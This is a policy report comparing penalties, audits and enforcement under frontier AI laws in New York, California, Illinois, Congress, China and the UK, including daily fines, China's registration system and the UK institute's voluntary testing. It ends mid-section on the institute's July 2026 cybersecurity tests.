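Section 1427 of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Violations* (2026), sets the amounts. They apply to the same four breaches as in California: defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. Because only the first violation in New York has the lower cap, the gap between the two states widens with each further violation. Four violations could cost $10 million in New York and $4 million in California, and eight could cost $22 million and $8 million. A developer can also be penalized in both states for the same omission. A transparency report that leaves out the developer's test results would breach both laws, so a first omission could cost $2 million.

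Section 1427 does not define a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a developer publishes a defective report in March and violates its framework in June, and the attorney general sues over both in September. If the June breach counts as subsequent because it came later, the maximum is $4 million. If a breach counts as subsequent only after a court has found an earlier violation, the maximum is $2 million. The developer could argue that a higher penalty for repetition assumes an earlier warning, while the state could answer that the clause requires only an earlier violation, not an earlier judgment.

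The section also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 has no such clause. This argument will rarely defeat a suit by the attorney general, because none of the four breaches requires harm. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer could blame the criminal or the hospital's outdated software. But if the developer had skipped a cybersecurity test promised in its framework, it would still have violated the framework, though the judge might consider the violation less severe.

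The argument would be more useful if the hospital sued for negligence, which it would have to do under general law because the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue. The word "factor" might even let a developer blame its model's unexpected behaviour. But California no longer lets a company that developed an AI system defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

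### The governor's amendment

New York's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. Hochul signed it that December with a memo that raised concerns and made her signature conditional on changes, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

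The main argument for the amendment was uniformity. The Future of Privacy Forum describes concerns that differing state laws would create a patchwork for developers that operate nationwide, and the amendment copied much of California's wording. Uniformity is a good reason to align duties, because a developer can then write one framework for both states. It is a weaker reason to align penalties, since a company that complies pays none in either state and a $10 million maximum in New York would not have forced it to write a second framework. The original law also made the amount depend on severity, which answers the objection developers could raise that $30 million is harsh for an honest mistake under an untested law.

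The amendment also removed "injunctive or declaratory relief", a remedy that may have mattered more than the civil penalties. The original clause, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), allowed both, but the current clause provides only for penalties. New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business, but a single skipped test might not qualify.

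Some legislators now want much higher penalties than the original ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill called RAISE Act 2.0, which would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would also require annual outside safety audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could no longer avoid the stricter duties.

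### A permanent supervisor in New York

The amendment moved oversight under the RAISE Act from the state's homeland security division to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Cooley notes that the department already has experience with reports of cyberattacks. The office will receive summaries of large developers' internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, members of the public will also be able to report incidents.

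New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did, while California allows 15 days. However, New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline will apply to few events.

Large developers will pay for the office, because the department divides all the costs of administering the law among them under section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). That should make the office less vulnerable to budget cuts than the EU's AI Office. Developers must also renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if their details or the model's ownership change.

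The office can charge $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for a missing or uncorrected statement, plus an amount equal to any unpaid fees. Wiley reads section 1427 as also covering a missing statement, which would let the attorney general seek up to $1 million more. Section 1428 supports that reading because it makes the daily penalty "in addition to any other penalty". The section does not expressly allow the office to shut down an unregistered developer's model.

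A permanent supervisor could in theory make up for smaller penalties by catching more breaches. Suppose a developer had a 5% chance under the original law of paying the full $10 million for skipping a promised test, an expected cost of $500,000. With a $1 million maximum, the chance would have to rise to 50% to keep the expected cost the same. If the original chance was more than 10%, no supervisor could make up the difference, because even a developer certain to be caught would pay at most $1 million.

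The office is unlikely to make the most important breaches much easier to detect. A shortened biological-weapons evaluation is much harder to discover than a missing framework, which anyone can already notice, and the developer's own summary may not reveal it. The amendment also removed two sources of evidence, an annual independent audit and protections for employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Those workers will have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

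The office could recover some of this evidence through its power to add reporting requirements. For example, it could require developers to state when each evaluation began and ended, which version of the model they tested and how many attempts the testers made. Specific statements like these would be easier to prove false than a vague claim that the testing was "extensive".

Enforcement also depends on detected violations leading to a lawsuit. The current text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* on Public.Law requires the office to consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general, but does not require it to send them. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement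 team devoted solely to AI. The unit was still hiring lawyers that month. In September, the attorney general had urged workers at AI companies to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity.

### Illinois and the independent auditor

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits from 2028. New York had dropped its audit requirement four months earlier, and California does not require independent audits either.

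An auditor with access to a developer's records could find breaches that a regulator reading only a summary would miss. If the developer's framework promised a three-week biological-weapons evaluation, the auditor could check this against the dated transcripts and the invoices of the virologists who graded the answers. An audit that raised the chance of discovering a breach from 5% to 50% would increase the expected penalty as much as a tenfold rise in the maximum penalty.

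That benefit depends on how independent the auditor is. A firm that a developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report a breach for fear of losing the client. New York's original law would have made developers publish a redacted version of each audit report, so that outsiders could at least question a report that found suspiciously few problems.

The same dispute has arisen over the Great American AI Act, a draft in the US House of Representatives that would also rely on independent auditors. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the technology trade group NetChoice said the audits could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, answered that going without the auditors was riskier. Hedger's objection is stronger against publishing an audit than against conducting one,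 because auditors can be bound to confidentiality.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

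The order does not cancel any state law, because a president has no power to do that. Congress can override state laws by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued this since the order appeared. EPIC makes a similar objection to a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation.

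Even so, Colorado narrowed its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the act, and the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's governor had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

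Federal pressure had a clearer target in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law similar to California's. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia later unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

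The Justice Department has since merged its task force into a larger one, established by a memorandum of 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body will focus on criminals, fraudsters and foreign governments that misuse AI. It inherited the old task force's staff and open matters, so it could still sue a state. New York's law may be easier to defend against such a suit than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which helps the state rebut a claim that it is regulating business elsewhere.

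Congress could settle the matter by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The technology industry still wants a single national standard. Its trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing without limiting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

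The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have set national rules and barred new state obligations on risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the New York and California laws. In November, one of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might proceed without him.

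### The FTC's inquiry and the White House accord

The federal government already has some powers it can use while Congress debates new ones. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so it could obtain test records that New York's new office has no express power to demand. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally has to obtain an order against the company first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

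A day before the FTC official spoke to Reuters, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It might still have an indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its testing, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, whether or not the company had signed anything.

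### Federal bills with stronger powers

Democratic Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have proposed much stronger enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that they introduced the bill on 24 September, and PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as led by Warner. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set binding standards, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Because the board would set the standard, a developer could not lower its legal obligations by writing a vaguer framework.

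In July Warner had introduced a narrower bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by the computation used to train it. This definition would cover a dangerous model too small to meet the New York and California thresholds, but it would also leave more room for argument about which models are covered.

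An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is even harsher. According to LegisLetter, it would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The bill went to a Senate committee.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model's development or release. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government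 might also be able to block an unsafe release through the federal courts. The talks also covered a ban on some state enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. A law along the lines the senators discussed would give the federal government powers close to the European Commission's.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Warner and Schatz bill, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has said existing powers are adequate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would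 need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### When a daily penalty overtakes a fixed one

Suppose a developer's framework promises a three-week biological-weapons evaluation before release, and the developer releases the model without it. A fixed maximum of $1 million is the same whether the developer runs the evaluation the next day or never. At $250,000 a day, the total reaches $1 million on the fourth day. The developer could owe $5.25 million if it starts the evaluation on release and finishes 21 days later, or $22.5 million if it finishes after 90 days.

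The daily rates in New York's law and the various bills produce very different totals:

| Law or bill | Penalty per day | First day above $1 million | After 21 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (missing disclosure statement) | $1,000 | Day 1,001 | $21,000 | $90,000 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 | Day 11 | $2.1 million | $9 million |
| Warner and Schatz bill | Up to $250,000 | Day 5 | $5.25 million | $22.5 million |
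| RAISE Act 2.0 (first violation) | Up to $1 million | Day 2 | $21 million | $90 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million | Day 2 | $21 million | $90 million |

The totals are the least a developer would owe if the law sets a minimum penalty, but a judge or regulator could choose much less if it sets a maximum.

The daily penalty gives a developer a reason to correct an existing breach. At $250,000 a day, finishing the evaluation ten days sooner could save it $2.5 million.

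This calculation assumes that the violation continues until the developer runs the test. The developer could argue that it broke its promise only once, on the day of release, and owes a single day's penalty. A law can rule out that argument by stating that a missing evaluation is a new violation on each day the model remains available. Warner's July bill similarly ties its penalty to availability.

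Daily penalties are weak against breaches that end quickly. If a law treated the attack on Hugging Face as one violation spread over three days, the maximum at $250,000 a day would be $750,000, less than a single penalty of $1 million. A legislature might therefore combine a fixed penalty for the breach with a daily penalty for each day the developer leaves it uncorrected.

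## China: administrative sanctions and suspension of services

A developer that ignores China's testing duty is more likely to lose access to the Chinese public than to pay a large fine. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which impose the duty, contain no fine of their own. The authorities rely on a registration system, orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties in older network and data laws. They can use all of these without going to court first. A company can challenge a penalty afterwards, but it normally stays in force in the meantime.

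### Registration before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, in addition to carrying out the security assessment. The filing describes the service, the type of algorithm it uses and the provider's assessment of that algorithm.

The CAC applies Article 17 more strictly than its wording suggests. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider of a public generative AI service to apply to the CAC for an assessment before launch. The final version narrowed the duty to services with influence over the public (Library of Congress, 2023). In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the article requires providers to "carry out security assessments" but does not require them to wait for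 approval. The 2022 rules on algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts.

In practice, the CAC treats registration as a condition of launch. ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) calls the process mandatory and reports that 120 generative AI services completed it in May and June 2026, bringing the total to 988. Local regulators registered another 68 apps and features that connect to a model the CAC has approved, so a company that builds on someone else's model also has to register.

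App stores help enforce the system. Huawei has added a special review of AI registrations to its store, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. An unregistered chatbot may therefore never reach most phone users, even if no official has looked at it. Article 20 lets the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked, so a foreign developer cannot avoid the rules by serving Chinese users from abroad.

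### What the assessment tests

The assessment mainly checks a model's outputs and training data. Its details come from *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) by TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard has since followed it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the socialist system, discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics, infringements of privacy or copyright, and answers too unreliable for a specialised use such as medicine.

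A provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The document also limits refusals to 5% of a sample of questions the model should answer, for example about Chinese history and culture, to discourage providers from making it silent on sensitive subjects.

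A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet these pass marks. That failure rate may be tolerable for common faults such as clumsy or biased remarks, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen. The assessment is not designed to find the rare failures that matter for catastrophic risks.

TC260's document tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the possible use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass mark for these risks, so a developer could skip a biological-weapons evaluation and still meet every numerical requirement.

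China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 2026. The new Article 20 on AI provides for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, according to 金歆's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), an article on the amendment. This commitment applies to the state rather than to developers, and none of the law's penalty articles refers to it.

The nearest thing to a sanction is Article 62 of the same law, which penalises a company that fails to act immediately on "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its products, or to report them promptly. A developer that discovered its model could break out of a test environment, and then released it unchanged, might fall under that clause. It would be harder to punish a developer that had never tested for escapes, because the underlying duty begins when a company discovers the risk.

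### From a warning to suspension

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the authorities apply the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, if those laws penalise the conduct. Otherwise the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the breach or the breach is serious. The police can also impose penalties for breaches of public security, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is criminal.

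Suppose a company launches a chatbot without a security assessment but handles user data properly and removes banned content. None of the three laws clearly penalises the missing assessment, so the company would probably receive a warning and a deadline. If it ignored the deadline, regulators could suspend the service. The company might also be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 algorithm rules for failing to file its algorithm.

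The April 2023 draft was harsher. PwC notes that the final text dropped both fines and the power to terminate a service. The fine would have mattered little, because *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), DigiChina's translation of the draft, gives a maximum of 100,000 yuan, or about $14,300. Dropping the power to terminate was formally a bigger change, but Article 21 of the final text sets no maximum length for a suspension, and a two-year suspension may affect a company about as much as termination.

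The authorities can also put pressure on a company before they punish it. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections by explaining where their training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials who find a significant security risk can summon the company's head for an interview, and the company must then correct the problem. The authorities also enter violations of that law in public credit records.

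### Fines in the laws on networks and data

The three laws have very different maximum fines. The dollar figures below use a rate of about 7 yuan to the dollar, taken from the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

| Law | Breach with the highest fine | Maximum for the company | Maximum for a responsible manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Security failures or a failure to remove banned content, with exceptionally severe consequences | 10 million yuan ($1.43 million) | 1 million yuan ($143,000) |
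| Data Security Law | Endangering national security by mishandling "core" state data, or seriously breaching the rules on exporting important data | 10 million yuan ($1.43 million) | 1 million yuan ($143,000) |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Serious misuse of personal information | 50 million yuan ($7.1 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan ($143,000) and a temporary ban from senior posts |

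The first two maximums are small for a large technology company and close to the $1 million in California's SB 53. Only the Personal Information Protection Law ties a maximum fine to turnover. For a company with turnover of 100 billion yuan, the 5% maximum would be 5 billion yuan, 500 times the Cybersecurity Law's maximum.

Most breaches of the Cybersecurity Law carry fines far below the maximum. According to CSET's translation, a company that neglects its security duties can initially receive a warning and a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or causes harm, and to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan after an incident such as a large data leak. Fines can exceed 2 million yuan only when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as the loss of an important network's main functions.

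The January amendment raised these amounts. Previously, the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator's security failure was 100,000 yuan. The law firm A&O Shearman (2025) notes that the maximum for failing to remove banned content rose from 500,000 to 10 million yuan.

That law treats banned content more severely than weak security. At the highest penalty tier, both carry a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. But for banned content, such as forbidden political material that a chatbot keeps producing, the authorities must also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. The article on security failures includes no such order.

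Managers can be liable too, whereas SB 53 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act penalize the developer. The fines are modest for a senior executive at a successful AI company. A ban from senior posts would be a much greater threat, but it applies only to violations involving personal information.

The amended Cybersecurity Law also requires the authorities to reduce or waive a penalty where China's general law on administrative penalties calls for it. Under the general law, a company is not penalised if it promptly corrects a minor breach before it causes harm. This gives a developer a much stronger reason to cooperate after officials find a problem than to prevent it.

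### The Didi fine

In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The case concerned data, not AI testing. The CAC found 16 violations, including the illegal collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and the excessive collection of 107 million pieces of facial recognition data.

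Didi's fine was about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue of roughly 174 billion yuan, close to the 5% maximum for misusing personal information. It was about 800 times the highest fine in the current Cybersecurity Law. No Chinese law would clearly allow a fine that large for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

When it was fined, Didi had already been under a different penalty for a year. In July 2021, days after it listed in New York, the CAC stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. The ban on new users lasted until January 2023. Didi's revenue fell by about 33 billion yuan in 2022, roughly four times the fine. Pandemic lockdowns also reduced journeys, so the restrictions explain only part of the fall, and lost revenue is not the same as lost profit. Even so, the restrictions may well have cost Didi as much as the fine did.

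The case also suggests how officials might pressure an AI developer. Most chatbots store conversations that contain personal information, so an investigation that began with a safety complaint could uncover a data violation with a much higher maximum fine. Data rules already apply to AI products. 金歆 describes a Beijing company whose app, which included an AI avatar feature, secretly recorded which other apps its users installed and removed.

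### Enforcement against AI services in 2026

The CAC's largest recorded action against AI services began in April 2026, as part of its yearly "Qinglang" campaigns to clean up the internet. In the first phase, the authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and nine open-source datasets, and acted against more than 26,000 accounts. 信報財經新聞's *網信辦清朗行動第一階段處置違規AI產品1.4萬款*, a Hong Kong report, puts the failure to register models first among the campaign's targets. The others included weak safety review, deliberately corrupted training data and missing labels on AI-generated content.

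The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. By early September the authorities had acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, and removed over 5.61 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The count of websites and apps probably covers only the second phase, because it is much lower than the first phase's count of products.

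The campaign's totals are weak evidence of how the authorities treat developers of powerful models. The 14,000 products are about 14 times the number of services that have ever completed registration, so most were probably small websites and agents built on other companies' models. The CAC did not report how many it removed for lack of registration. The examples it published in September were platforms with sexual or harmful content and accounts that impersonated public figures, not models that had missed a safety test.

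Local offices also bring cases. Regulators in Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people, penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. The small number of cases in this one enforcement update suggests that formal penalties are much rarer than removals.

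In a separate campaign on personal information, officials ordered corrections far more often than they imposed penalties. From April to August 2026, they told the makers of more than 4,000 apps and software kits to correct violations, and publicly named over 1,100. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that just over 400 were penalised, including those removed from app stores. That is about one penalty for every ten orders to correct.

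The CAC has also acted against large companies. In April it found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, had not labelled AI-generated content properly. The authorities summoned, warned and penalised those responsible, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, but gave no details. Diario Libre's *China sanciona a plataformas digitales por no etiquetar contenido generado con IA* (2026) quotes an official promise of "severe" sanctions but gives no amounts, so it is unclear whether any fine would be, for example, 50,000 yuan or 2 million yuan.

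China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. A missing label is visible to anyone and can be proved with a screenshot, whereas showing that a developer tested a model badly would require the developer's records and specialists to interpret them.

### ByteDance and Alibaba withdraw companion features

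In June and July 2026 China's largest chatbot companies moved to remove popular features without any reported fine. New rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July, covering chatbots that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. ByteDance's Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, was due to shut the feature that let people design their own AI characters that day. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Alibaba's Qwen planned to shut down its human-like agents on 10 July and that Tencent's Yuanbao had acted in June.

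The fines are too small to explain these decisions. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a service endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. For Doubao, that maximum is less than 0.001 yuan per monthly user.

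The other powers in the rules are much more threatening. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers, among other things, how the service recognises a user in crisis and protects minors. App stores must check that the provider has completed it and must act against apps that break the rules, removing them if necessary. The authorities can also stop a service from registering new users, as they did with Didi.

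ByteDance's notice sent Doubao users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. A companion feature could have put a much larger general chatbot such as Doubao at risk, so the move makes sense if ByteDance wanted to keep offering companions while confining the regulatory risk to a smaller service.

The companies probably had other reasons for the withdrawals besides regulation. Doubao attributed the change to "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. But the timing strongly suggests that the rules contributed, because three rivals are unlikely to have lost interest in the same product within weeks of each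 other by chance. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) also connected the withdrawals with the rules.

The withdrawals show that control over market access can change what a large company does, even when the fine is trivial. They are weaker evidence that such control would make developers test their models, because ByteDance and Alibaba could comply by giving up a secondary feature, whereas a developer that had not tested its main model would have to delay the product its business depends on.

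### Dangerous capabilities and the draft export controls

China may soon restrict exports of AI with some of the capabilities that its security assessment leaves out. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, including high success rates at escaping test environments or copying itself. Other frontier models would need an export licence if, for example, they had at least two trillion parameters or were trained with at least 10^26 operations.

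The commerce ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Commercial and strategic motives are at least as plausible, since the draft curbs also cover solar technology and gene therapy.

The draft would not impose a general testing duty, but it would give developers a reason to test, because a developer would need to know whether its model could escape a test environment before it could tell whether an export was legal. The developer would lose foreign customers if the model escaped, so it would also have a reason to test less rigorously. An export ban would not stop it from offering the same model inside China. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simplified procedure.

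The ministries started collecting information without waiting for a final version. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since the day of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk could find no earlier revision of the export list that introduced such a requirement alongside a draft.

### A strict system or a lenient one

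China's system looks strict because officials control access to the market. They can block a service from launching, have it removed from app stores or suspend it, and a company that sues will usually be offline while it waits for a judgment. The European Commission can also withdraw a model, but it normally has to hear the provider first. The Chinese authorities have such wide discretion that companies struggle to judge the risk of sanctions, which encourages them to be very cautious, as ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have been in July.

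The same discretion allows officials to be lenient. The Interim Measures call for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and the final text dropped several of the draft's harsher provisions. Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal the government's support for the industry. On this view, the authorities punish many small operators but mostly leave alone the leading developers, whose success they want.

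Recent policy gives this view some support. In November 2026 China's National Data Administration published draft guidance under which an AI company that obeyed the law and took reasonable precautions could have its liability reduced or waived, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). But a company that took no such precautions would remain liable for the harm it caused. The draft could even encourage tests for dangerous capabilities if officials counted them as a reasonable precaution.

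Favouritism towards particular companies is harder to establish. The penalties on ByteDance and Didi show that size and success do not guarantee protection. But the CAC did not publish how much, if anything, ByteDance had to pay, so outsiders cannot compare its penalty with a smaller company's. Didi's case also suggests that official favour can end suddenly. The company had reportedly gone ahead with its New York listing despite the regulator's reservations.

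The evidence best fits a system that is strict about the risks the state has chosen to police, chiefly banned content, personal data and labelling, and lenient about the rest. It is lenient about catastrophic risks mostly because developers have no specific duty to address them, so the leniency extends to every developer, not just favoured ones. The CAC could probably change this without a new law. It could refuse to register a new model until the developer had tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and few developers would be in a position to ignore the demand.

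## The United Kingdom: testing without a legal power to compel it

The UK government's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. A developer that refuses breaks no law, and the institute cannot penalise it. The institute does have more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times the headcount of the safety unit at the EU's AI Office.

### What the institute can and cannot do

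The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its job as examining and testing new types of AI so that officials would understand what each new model could do. When ministers later changed its name, they gave it a team on criminal misuse but no power over developers. Their statement to the UK Parliament described its work as based on partnerships with frontier AI companies.

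The institute is part of the government and has no statute of its own, so a government could move it, shrink it or close it without passing a law. In July 2025 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). That department no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, and the minister for AI now makes statements to Parliament from the Cabinet Office.

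No law entitles the institute to access models or documents, or to order corrections. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Suppose the institute found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the developer thought the finding exaggerated. The institute could warn the developer and the prime minister, but the developer could still release the model.

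Several leading developers do cooperate. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

Under a voluntary system, the developer decides which model to share, when and in what form. It could offer only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, or allow two days for tests that need three weeks. It could also withhold its own test records. Unlike the European Commission, the institute has to negotiate the terms of access. Even if an access agreement were a binding contract, a developer could decline to sign another for its next model.

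### The tests of July 2026

Developers can still voluntarily give the institute access that users of the public product do not have. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking requests.

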